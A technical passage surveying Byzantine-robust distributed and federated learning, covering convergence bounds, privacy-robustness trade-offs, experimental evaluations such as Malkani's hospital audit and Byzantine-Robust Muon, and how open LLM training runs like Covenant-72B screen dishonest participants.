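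The bound under the weaker assumptions is weak. $\Delta_0$ is at least $L$ times the initial excess loss, and smoothness alone limits the initial squared gradient to twice that product. So if $R \ge 1$, the bound is no better than an algorithm that never moves would achieve, again ignoring constants and logarithms. In the example, $\sqrt{\kappa d}/\varepsilon_{\text p}$ reaches 1 at eight parameters even with $\varepsilon_{\text p} = 1$. The theorem describes how the errors combine, but it does not guarantee any progress for models of realistic size. Islamov and colleagues successfully trained small networks on MNIST, but with $\varepsilon_{\text p}$ between 3 and 23, and their privacy result covers only values below 1. At 23, the factor $e^{\varepsilon_{\text p}}$ is about ten billion, which is too large to be a meaningful limit.

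Another approach is to add the noise after aggregation, so that it no longer hides Byzantine messages. Nobody may then see the individual messages, so the workers have to compute the aggregate under cryptographic protection. *GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) does this without a server. Small committees of workers hold encrypted shares of the messages and search for the median of each coordinate by repeatedly counting how many values lie below a chosen number. Only noisy counts become public. If values lie between $-1$ and 1, eleven counts are enough to locate the median to within 0.001.

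The noise in each count does not depend on the number of workers, so in a large network it hardly moves the median. The noise must grow with the number of parameters, however, because every coordinate needs its own search within the same privacy budget. The protocol tolerates fewer than $n/4$ Byzantine workers, whereas the median by itself tolerates almost $n/2$. It also assumes that the attacker chooses which workers to corrupt before the protocol starts, so it does not cover workers corrupted while it is running.

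### When the server has clean data

Trusted data can help the server tell apart two worlds in which the workers send the same messages, as in the hospital example. This can work even when most workers are Byzantine.

Suppose the server computes a gradient $g_0$ on its own data, discards every message farther than $r$ from $g_0$, and averages the rest with $g_0$. The result is within $r$ of $g_0$, so if $g_0$ is within $h$ of the honest gradient, the total error is at most $r + h$. By the one-step inequality, the loss falls whenever the honest gradient is longer than $r + h$. The proof does not use $f$, so the guarantee holds even if all $n$ workers are Byzantine. But a server that trained only on its own data would have an error of at most $h$, so using the workers' messages weakens the worst-case guarantee.

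Trusted data help when the attack is easy to spot. Suppose ten workers each estimate a mean from 10,000 data points with standard deviation 1. Four are honest and report values near the true mean of 0, and six are Byzantine and report 5. No majority-based rule can find the right answer. A server with 100 trusted points can estimate the mean to within about 0.1, so it can identify the four honest workers and average their reports. That average is within about 0.005 of the true mean, which makes it roughly 20 times as accurate as an estimate from the trusted data alone.

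A Byzantine majority can prevent this with a subtler attack. Four of the Byzantine workers invent data with a mean of 0.1, and the other two stay silent. The server then receives data from two equally large groups whose means differ by only one standard error of the server's own sample. Whatever the server does, its answer is off by at least 0.05 with a probability of at least 31% for at least one of the two possible choices of which group is honest. Against a Byzantine majority, the size of the trusted dataset therefore limits the guaranteed accuracy, and extra data from the workers improve the result only if the attackers' data are far enough from the true mean.

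Privacy is one reason clean data are often unavailable. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* notes that representative samples at the server may resemble the workers' own data, which raises the same privacy concerns that keep those data local. Islamov and colleagues cite a method for private and robust training that relies on an external dataset without privacy restrictions. Such data may come from a different distribution, and then $g_0$ has a bias that does not shrink as the server collects more of them.

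## How the guarantees compare with measured performance

The theory predicts that when workers hold different data, training can fail well before half of them are Byzantine. It also predicts that the error stays under a computable bound as long as the Byzantine fraction is below that failure point. Allouah and colleagues tested both predictions on two small problems in *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023).

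### The fraction at which training fails

The first test used logistic regression, a linear classifier, trained on a tenth of MNIST. Ten honest workers each held images of a single digit, and between one and nine Byzantine workers sent reversed gradients. The server took 500 steps, using nearest neighbour mixing followed by Krum, the trimmed mean or one of the two medians. All four combinations failed when there were four or more Byzantine workers, which is when they made up more than a quarter of all workers (4 of 14).

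The breakdown formula $1/(2+B^2)$ gives one quarter when $B^2 = 2$. Allouah and colleagues describe their theorem as the first formal justification for failures this far below one half. But the theorem does not show that this particular failure was unavoidable. Pixel values are bounded, so the gradient of the classification loss is bounded too, and the honest workers' disagreement has a finite limit $G$ even with $B = 0$. With these constants, the breakdown point is one half. With four Byzantine workers, the error may have been finite but too large for a useful model, and another algorithm might have done better.

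If $B^2 = 2$, the convergence theorem requires $\kappa < 0.5$. With one Byzantine worker among eleven, the proven coefficient $\kappa$ for mixing followed by a trimmed mean is 1.39, so the theorem gives no guarantee. In the experiment, however, failures began only at four Byzantine workers.

### Estimating G and B

Nobody can check a condition on the gradients at every possible $\theta$, so Allouah and colleagues used a heuristic. They first trained without Byzantine workers to find a minimiser $\theta_*$. They then picked a point very far away, with every parameter equal to 10,000, and measured the honest gradients at 101 evenly spaced points on the line between the two. The largest variance on the line gave an estimate of $G^2$ for $B = 0$. For the two-constant condition, they tried 100 values of $B^2$, computed for each the smallest $G^2$ that satisfied the condition at all 101 points,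 and kept the pair with the lowest value of

$$\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}\,G^2.$$

The bound with $B = 0$ was so much larger than the other bound that they call it vacuous for practical purposes. In the earlier regression example, the variance $\theta^2/4$ of the honest gradients is 25 million at $\theta = 10{,}000$, so with one Byzantine worker among five the bound with $B = 0$ is about 8.3 million. With $B = 0$, a single constant has to cover the disagreement between honest gradients even at models that training will leave within a few steps. With $G = 0$ and $B = 1$, which fit that example exactly, the bound is zero.

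For any given $B$, the estimate of $G$ can only be too low, because workers may disagree more at points off the line. The heuristic also cannot detect a breakdown, because it only tries values of $B^2$ up to $(n-2f)/f$, where the denominator reaches zero, and $B = 0$ always gives a finite bound on 101 points. The observed failure at one quarter is therefore compatible with the theory, but nobody predicted it from a separate measurement of $B$.

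### Predicting the size of the error

The second problem was least-squares regression on mg, a small public dataset. Each honest worker held one data point, so the workers' data differed about as much as possible. In a first run with seven honest and three Byzantine workers, the server used mixing and a trimmed mean for 40,000 steps. Training converged under four kinds of attack, though more slowly than without Byzantine workers. No theory with $B = 0$ covers this result, because least squares generally has no finite $G$ when $B = 0$.

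Allouah and colleagues then compared the error with a bound for 20 honest workers and between 1 and 19 Byzantine ones. They used the constants derived earlier for convex losses, with $B^2 = 2L_{\max}/\mu - 1$. If

$$\kappa\left(\frac{3L_{\max}}{\mu} - 1\right) \le 1,$$

then $1 - \kappa B^2$ is at least $1/3$, and the error floor $\kappa G^2/(2\mu(1-\kappa B^2))$ is at most

$$\frac{3\kappa}{\mu}\cdot\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{H}}\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_i(\theta_*)\|^2.$$

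Least squares suits this comparison because $\mu$, $L$ and the minimiser all have exact formulas.

On a logarithmic scale, the bound and the measured loss had similar shapes, especially when few workers were Byzantine. When more than a quarter were Byzantine, the bound exceeded the loss at the start of training, so a server that never updated the model would have satisfied it. Allouah and colleagues suspect that this is an artefact of the proof. The condition on $\kappa$ supports their explanation. Since $L_{\max}$ is at least $\mu$, the condition requires $\kappa \le 1/2$, and no rule has a coefficient that small when more than a quarter of the workers are Byzantine. For $L_{\max} = 10\mu$, even an ideal rule meets the condition only if at most one worker in 31 is Byzantine.

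The match also depends on how they obtained $\kappa$. They measured the ratio of squared aggregation error to honest variance at every step under each of the four attacks, and used the largest value. They used this instead of the proven coefficient, which is 0.53 for one Byzantine worker among 21 and already violates the condition. The comparison is therefore a fairly good test of the part of the proof that goes from aggregation error to training error, but it can't test the guarantee against other attacks, which might produce a larger ratio.

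Larger models also show the predicted dependence on heterogeneity. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* reports tests on CIFAR-10 with a network of 11 million parameters and 25 workers, eight of them Byzantine. Accuracy under one attack was 69% when workers held very different data, 87% when the data were more alike, and 90% when they were nearly the same. The paper does not measure the constants in its theorem, so these results support the predicted direction of the effect but do not test its predicted size.

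### Why the bounds are pessimistic

The bounds allow for the largest permitted aggregation error in every round, for constants $G$ and $B$ that hold at every $\theta$, and for an adversary that sees every honest message. Real faults may be far milder, and a robust rule may then bring no benefit. In *Byzantine-Robust Muon*, averaging matched or beat the geometric median in each of twelve comparisons under the milder attacks, when the server put the messages into buckets of two before applying either rule.

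### Surviving a list of attacks

The same paper includes a stronger test that reverses the ranking. The attacker had only four candidate messages but could see what the bucketed geometric median would return for each, and chose accordingly. Averaging fell from 88.7% accuracy to 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes. The geometric median did better but still lost more than half of its accuracy, falling from 88.1% to 36.5%.

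The guarantees hold for any messages that $f$ adversarial workers could send, whereas experiments test only the attacks that somebody has implemented. González, Guerraoui and colleagues (2025) present *ByzFL*, a software library for running such experiments. They explain that the field lacked a standard benchmark and most published results came from custom code with differing assumptions, attacks and measures of success.

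Their library reports a "worst-case" accuracy, which can be misread. For each attack on a list supplied by the user, the library records the highest test accuracy at any point in training, then reports the lowest of these values. If a model reaches 85% in round 100 and ends at 30%, the library records 85% for that attack. As with theorems about the best iterate, the server can't identify round 100 as the best without clean test data. The minimum also covers only the attacks on the list.

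The list of attacks matters a great deal in González and colleagues' example, which has ten honest workers with very different data and two Byzantine workers. A trimmed mean with clipping and mixing did well against one of three attacks and poorly against the other two. The library can also tune an attack's strength in each round to push the aggregate as far as possible from the honest mean. This is a harder test than using a fixed strength, but not the hardest. Large errors in changing directions partly cancel over a run, so an attacker may do more harm with smaller errors that always point the same way.

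Weak attacks also make it hard to compare threat models. Boudou and colleagues note that experiments consistently find worse performance on new data under Byzantine attacks than under data poisoning. These experiments alone cannot show whether Byzantine workers are inherently more harmful or whether the poisoning attacks tried so far are just weaker, so Boudou and colleagues compared the two threat models theoretically.

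### Large populations and small ones

The damage an attacker can do depends on the share of workers it controls. *Back to the Drawing Board*, which Shejwalkar and colleagues first released in 2021, evaluated poisoning under the conditions of production systems, where a company may train on a very large number of customers' devices. They concluded that such training was highly robust in practice, even with simple defences that use few resources. Their study concentrated on attacks that lower a model's overall accuracy, so it is weaker evidence about attacks that plant one specific error.

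Large populations are also the easy case in theory. Suppose 0.1% of a million devices are Byzantine, and the server samples 1,000 devices per round. On average, one sampled device is Byzantine, and more than ten are Byzantine in about one round in a hundred million. A trimmed mean that allows for ten Byzantine devices has a proven coefficient of 0.06, so the convergence theorem applies for any $B^2$ up to about 16.

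This calculation assumes that the sample resembles the population. *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (2026) points out that the conditions for robustness must hold among the workers active in each round. Suppose a system has 1,000 honest devices and ten Byzantine ones, and only 15 of the honest devices are online late at night. If all ten Byzantine devices stay connected, they make up 40% of the active workers, although they are 1% of the population. The number of active workers may also fall below the minimum that a rule such as Krum needs.

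Hospitals that train together are at the other end of the scale. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, tested eight aggregation rules on medical data split the way real institutions hold it, with one dataset from four hospitals and two from six centres or regions each. With four hospitals, one Byzantine hospital is 25% of the workers. No rule can then have a $\kappa$ below 0.5, and the trimmed mean, which is the same as the median for four workers, has a proven coefficient of 4.5. The original version of Krum is not valid in this case because it requires $n \ge 2f+3$.

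Differences in dataset size cause a further problem. Federated systems often weight each worker by its amount of data, and in the skin-lesion dataset one centre holds 53.4% of the images. A weighted median therefore always returns that centre's update, even when nobody attacks. When that centre was Byzantine, accuracy under most attacks fell to about 12%, close to random guessing among the eight classes. The theorems in the preceding sections count workers equally. With weights, Byzantine workers must hold less than half of the total weight, and this centre alone holds more than half.

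### Damage from an attack and damage from lost data

When a large hospital turns Byzantine, the others lose its honest data and also receive its false messages. Malkani separated these effects by training once more with the hospital absent. The drop in performance from normal training to this control run is due to the missing data, and any further drop is due to the attack. Comparing the attacked run with the control run is close to how the theory measures success, because $(f,\varepsilon)$-resilience compares a model with the best one for the remaining honest workers.

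The table gives both drops in percentage points when the largest institution attacks, averaged over most of the attacks in the study. The first number is for missing data and the second for the attack. (For the cancer dataset, the measure is how well the model ranks patients by survival.)

| Rule | Heart disease, 4 hospitals | Breast cancer, 6 regions | Skin lesions, 6 centres |
|---|---|---|---|
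| Plain average | −8.2, −7.2 | −3.8, −18.8 | −10.6, −8.5 |
| Median | −19.1, +0.3 | −4.4, −3.6 | −7.5, −3.8 |
| Median, weighted by data | −4.5, −4.3 | −4.7, −7.9 | −11.4, −25.1 |
| Centred clipping | −19.0, −1.2 | −3.7, −8.7 | −10.4, −2.9 |

By this measure, the unweighted median almost entirely withstood the attacks on the heart-disease data. Malkani warns that without such controls, people may discard a defence that works. But without the same hospital, plain averaging lost only 8.2 points, compared with 19.1 for the median. Much of the loss listed in the table under missing data must therefore come from using a median on three hospitals. In total, the median lost 18.8 points and plain averaging lost 15.4, so the robust rule did not help there.

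Averages over hospitals can also hide damage. On the heart-disease data, the attack that was mildest on average sent false updates that stayed within the normal spread of honest ones. It barely affected the worst-served honest hospital under plain averaging, but that hospital lost 9.5 points under the median. The honest loss is itself an average, so a small $\varepsilon$ would not rule out such damage to one hospital.

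Malkani's recommended rule is centred clipping without weights. It shortens each message's difference from a reference vector to at most a fixed radius $\tau$, then averages the resulting vectors. When nobody attacked, it was within 0.2 points of plain averaging on two datasets and better on the third. Yet *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (2025) shows that this rule has no finite $\kappa$. Suppose the reference vector is 0, all $n-f$ honest workers send 0, and the $f$ Byzantine workers send $\tau/2$. The server clips nothing and returns $f\tau/(2n)$. The honest variance is zero, so an $(f,\kappa)$-robust rule with any finite $\kappa$ would have to return the honest average, 0.

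The rule still keeps each Byzantine message from moving the output by more than $\tau/n$ in one pass, so $f$ of them can move it by at most $f\tau/n$. That limit is useful if $\tau$ is close to the spread of the honest updates. Malkani chose $\tau$ using validation data from honest hospitals, but a real server would have to choose it without knowing who is honest. The audit is also limited by its use of linear models (on fixed image features for the skin lesions) and by breast-cancer test sets that contain only 32 deaths.

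### Muon and other current optimisers

Most of the theorems so far concern gradient descent, whose step is proportional to the aggregated gradient. Large language models are usually trained with other optimisers. The standard one is AdamW, which rescales each parameter's step using the history of its gradients. Muon, a newer optimiser, treats each layer's parameters as a matrix. A matrix's singular values are the factors by which it stretches space along perpendicular directions. Muon takes a running average of the gradients and sets all of the average's singular values to 1, so that the model moves equally far in every direction.

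*Byzantine-Robust Muon* analyses the robust version, in which workers send local momentum and the server applies a robust rule, then equalises the singular values. The step therefore has a fixed size, however long the messages are. A fixed size alone does not protect the step's direction, as the earlier example of rescaled averages showed.

The core of the proof is short if workers send full gradients without momentum. Let $g$ be the honest gradient, $R$ the aggregate and $e = R - g$ its error. Write $\|\cdot\|_*$ for the sum of a matrix's singular values. Muon moves the model by $-\eta D$, where $D$ has no singular value above 1 and $\langle R, D\rangle = \|R\|_*$. Then

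$$\langle g, D\rangle = \|R\|_* - \langle e, D\rangle \ge \|R\|_* - \|e\|_* \ge \|g\|_* - 2\|e\|_*.$$

With smoothness defined for the matching pair of norms, the loss changes in one step by at most

$$-\eta\,\big(\|g\|_* - 2\|e\|_*\big) + \frac{L\eta^2}{2}.$$

So the error must be shorter than half the gradient, whereas gradient descent needed it only to be shorter than the gradient.

To bound $\|e\|_*$, the paper assumes that it is at most $a$ times the average distance between two honest messages, where $a$ plays the part of $\kappa$. It also assumes that the honest gradients' average distance from their mean is at most $\zeta + B\|g\|_*$. Two messages are on average at most twice as far from each other as from their mean, so $2\|e\|_* \le 4a(\zeta + B\|g\|_*)$. Adding up $T$ steps gives

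$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\|g_t\|_* \le \frac{1}{1-4aB}\left(\frac{\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{H}}(\theta_0)-\mathcal{L}_{*,\mathcal{H}}}{\eta T} + \frac{L\eta}{2} + 4a\zeta\right),$$

provided that $4aB < 1$. The full theorem adds terms for gradient noise and momentum.

This condition is strict even when few workers are Byzantine, because $a$ does not shrink as their number falls. Suppose 19 of 20 workers send 0 and one sends 1. As in the lower bound on $\kappa$, the rule must return 0. But if the 1 is honest and one of the zeros comes from a Byzantine worker, the honest mean is $1/19$ and the average distance between honest messages is $2/19$, so $a$ is at least $1/2$. The same calculation gives $1/2$ for a thousand workers. The theorem therefore requires $B < 1/2$ whenever there may be even one Byzantine worker. The earlier regression example, with gradients $\theta$ and 0, has $B = 1$, so the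 theorem does not cover it. The coefficient $\kappa$ behaves differently because it compares squares, and a single distant worker adds much more to the variance than to the average distance.

The paper also proves separate guarantees, based on squared distances, that do not need this condition. Both sets of guarantees still differ from practice, because implementations equalise the singular values only approximately, with a few rounds of matrix multiplication. The theorem tolerates a small error, but the paper does not verify that the five rounds in its experiments keep the error small enough.

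Averaging over more rounds reduces gradient noise but makes the momentum lag behind the moving model, so the bound is best with a moderate amount of averaging. This detail of the theory does show up in the measurements. Under one attack, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 51% when the newest gradient had a weight of 3% in the running average, 74% at 10%, 83% at 30% and 73% at 100%.

The paper also trained a language model with 38 million parameters on short children's stories, using seven honest workers and two Byzantine ones. The server aggregated with a geometric median. Perplexity per byte, for which lower is better and 1 is perfect, was as follows:

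| Optimiser | No attack | Worst of three attacks |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 5.04 | 8.04 |
| AdamW | 2.27 | 2.36 |
| Muon | 1.88 | 1.94 |

The choice of optimiser affected the results much more than the attacks did. SGD's poor result may be partly due to tuning, because its best learning rate was at the edge of the range tried. AdamW did well, but it was only a baseline, and the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover it. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* describes all these tests as checks on simulated workers and makes no claim about security in deployment.

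### How open training runs deal with dishonest workers

The 72-billion-parameter model that volunteers trained over the internet is about 1,900 times larger than that language model. *Covenant-72B* reports that a validator scored the participants' updates and decided which to include in each round. It tested a sample of updates by measuring how much each lowered the loss on a small amount of text. It also ran checks that needed little compute on all participants, such as whether they were online and in sync with the current model.

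This approach needs trusted data, which hospitals often lack. Trusted data is easier to arrange here because the network assigns each participant its training text, so the validator can use the same text. If $g_0$ is the gradient on the validator's sample, a small update $u$ changes the loss on that sample by about $\langle g_0, u\rangle$. If this is negative for every accepted update, it is also negative for their average. So, to this approximation, the model improves on the sample even if most participants are Byzantine. But the argument holds only for small updates and doesn't cover text unlike the sample.

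*Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025), which describes the scoring system, reports difficulties that fit this analysis. Larger steps more often produced negative scores and inconsistent rankings. A participant that did the same thing in neighbouring rounds could receive very different scores, and the validator could not test every participant in every round. *Covenant-72B* therefore keeps a running ranking instead of relying on single scores.

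The system must also catch participants who do no work, since everyone can see the submitted updates and could copy one to earn a positive score. The validator therefore compares how much an update improves results on the participant's assigned text and on random text. An update from honest training should help more on the assigned text, while a copied update should help about equally on both.

As a last safeguard, *Covenant-72B* scales updates relative to their median length, so that no single update can dominate the average. This is not an $(f,\kappa)$-robust rule. Suppose four honest workers send 10 and a Byzantine worker sends $-1{,}000$. If the server rescales every message to the median length, the false one becomes $-10$ and the average is 6. An $(f,\kappa)$-robust rule would return 10, because the honest workers agree exactly. The average still points in the right direction. When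 all honest workers send the same vector $g$, the error is at most $\frac{2f}{n}\|g\|$, which is smaller than $\|g\|$ as long as $f < n/2$. By the one-step inequality for gradient descent, the loss would still fall. When honest messages differ, the rescaling also distorts their average, and no such simple bound applies.

*Agora* describes a component called the Authorizer, which checks whether a machine has enough memory, bandwidth and speed before it may join. An operator can also restrict a run to certain types of chip. The aim is to keep disruptive machines out of the training network instead of detecting and removing them later. These checks prevent failures from inadequate hardware, but a machine that passes them can still send false gradients.

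None of these mechanisms is a median, a trimmed mean or a version of Krum, and the convergence theorems for robust rules do not apply to them. The largest open runs therefore do not test those theorems, and the runs' success is not evidence that the robust rules would work at that scale.
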